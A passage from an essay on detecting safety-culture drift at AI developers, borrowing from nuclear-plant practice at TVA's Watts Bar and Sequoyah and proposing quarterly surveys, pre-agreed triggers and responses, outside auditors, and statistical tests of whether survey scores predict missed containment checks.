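| Both sources together | 1 | 0.2 | 84% |

Which rule to use depends on the response being considered. A warning from either source could justify a small step, such as spending an afternoon checking records, while warnings from both could justify delaying a launch. The bottom row is too favourable because the sources would sometimes be wrong at the same time. For example, a reorganization might both lower morale and hold up repairs.

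### A combined programme

The nuclear industry already combines several kinds of evidence. The Nuclear Energy Institute's revised guideline, *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014), relies more on quarterly panel reviews than on the assessments held every two years to detect change. Some plants had collected so much data that their review panels could no longer see what it meant, so the institute now advises each plant to choose the few sources that reveal most about its culture.

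Watts Bar had such a panel and it missed the warning signs, although TVA staff had helped write the guideline. NEI lets each site decide what its evidence means and what to do about it. An AI developer could commit itself more firmly by agreeing with its board on triggers and responses before it sees any results. The thresholds below are illustrations, and a company would need a year or two of its own data to set them properly.

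| Source | How often | Example of a trigger | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of about 15 questions | Every quarter | A key team's score is 0.2 points below its first-year average | Outside interviewers meet the team within two weeks |
| Questions about specific events | After every launch decision | More than 10% of planned safety tests were unfinished | The responsible executive explains the decision to the board in writing |
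| Reporting fraction, from log searches | Every quarter | Staff reported a third less of what they saw than a year earlier | An outside reviewer asks why people did not report |
| Overdue safety actions | Every month | More than 10% are at least 30 days late | No launch until staff complete them or the board accepts the delay in writing |
| Outside interviews | Twice a year, and after any trigger | Two people independently describe pressure to skip a check | The auditor examines the records of that check |

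If the same 40 people kept answering and the company's general mood stayed steady, the survey rule would raise a false alarm in about 1% of surveys. It would catch a real fall of 0.19 a little less than half the time in any one quarter, but a lasting decline could still be caught in the next survey, three months later.

After the interviewers find a cause and managers correct it, the company can check the result by repeating only part of the survey. Siegl and colleagues designed each of the six parts of Britain's nuclear survey to work by itself for this purpose.

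Agreeing on the rules beforehand matters because managers can drift too. If they choose a threshold after seeing a low score, they will probably choose one that allows the next launch. An outside auditor should keep the original thresholds and a dated record of every change. The company should not be allowed to postpone a survey because of a launch or reorganization.

### When the sources disagree

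A steady survey score alongside worsening records is a serious warning of drift. If the share of unfinished tests rises from 5% to 15% while staff are as satisfied as before, they may have come to see unfinished tests as normal. Repeating the survey would not help, so interviewers should ask about particular tests. Staff could also rate the same written scenarios as in earlier years, to show whether their standards have slipped.

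A falling survey score with steady records is harder to interpret. Staff may be angry about pay, or they may have noticed a hazard that nobody records. Managers may also be closing safety actions before the work is finished, which an auditor could check by inspecting a sample of closed actions. When survey scores and records both get worse, the company has good reason to act before it knows the cause. Steady results on both are mildly reassuring, but they wouldn't reveal a danger that staff accept and that is missing from the records.

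Evidence about drift can conflict, as it did at TVA's Sequoyah nuclear plant. In the 2013 survey, the plant was in the bottom quarter of the industry for safety culture, and its score had fallen since 2011. Yet TVA OIG's *Work Environment for Operators at Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* reports that the operators interviewed later generally felt free to raise concerns. In 2016, the NRC received 18 allegations about Sequoyah, more than about any other American plant except Watts Bar.

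The plant may have improved after 2013, or its problems may have been outside the operations department. The operators may also have been cautious with their interviewers. Because the results cover different people at different times, they can't show which of these explanations are correct. A company that wants to compare results from different sources should collect them from the same teams in the same quarter.

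Counts of complaints need similar care because complaints can cluster by chance. Watts Bar had 34 allegations in 2016, and 16 of them came in the last four months, after TVA had made many of its corrections. The inspector general took this as a worrying sign. But if 34 allegations arrived at random over a year, at least 16 would fall in the last four months about 7% of the time.

### Testing the survey at AI developers

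A survey could detect changes reliably without measuring anything related to safety. Comparing companies would hardly show whether its scores track safety, because there are so few leading developers. If researchers ranked three of them by survey score and by safety record, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. With five companies, they would match by chance only once in 120 times, but a match much short of perfect would be little evidence that the survey tracks safety.

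Outside experts could at least make the safety rankings more reliable. In the British study, 67 inspectors gave 186 ratings of 15 organizations, about 12 for each. AI experts could rate developers the same way, using records with company names removed and without seeing the survey scores.

Comparing teams would provide far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.27, researchers would need about 105 independent teams, or 21 from each of five companies. They should compare each team with its own company's average, so that differences between companies don't distort the result. Teams in one company still affect one another, so researchers would probably need more than 105.

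The outcome must happen often enough to count and must not depend on the opinions of the people surveyed. Researchers could use the share of required containment checks that a team missed, or the number of incidents found by searching logs, per 1,000 test runs. They could also plant harmless faults, such as a test environment with an unexpected network connection, and record how many each team noticed and reported.

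A developer should write down its predictions before the outcomes are known and deposit them with someone outside the company. Otherwise it could search for whichever comparison happens to work. Bergman and colleagues, for example, ran 96 analyses of how well safety climate predicted later incidents, covering 24 periods and four kinds of incident. A registered prediction would be more specific: "Teams in the lowest third on this survey will miss more containment checks next quarter than their record this quarter would suggest." The comparison with this quarter's record matters because a survey that only identifies teams with a bad record provides no new information.

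Researchers should also record every correction that managers make after a low score and analyse those teams separately, because the corrections may prevent the predicted failures. For teams with middling scores, they could randomly choose which managers see the results immediately and which see them three months later. If a score suggested serious danger, everyone responsible would have to see it immediately, even though that would weaken the experiment.

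A company that surveys quarterly would have eight rounds of predictions after two years. If the scores had added nothing to what the list of overdue actions showed, the company could drop the rating questions and keep the list.
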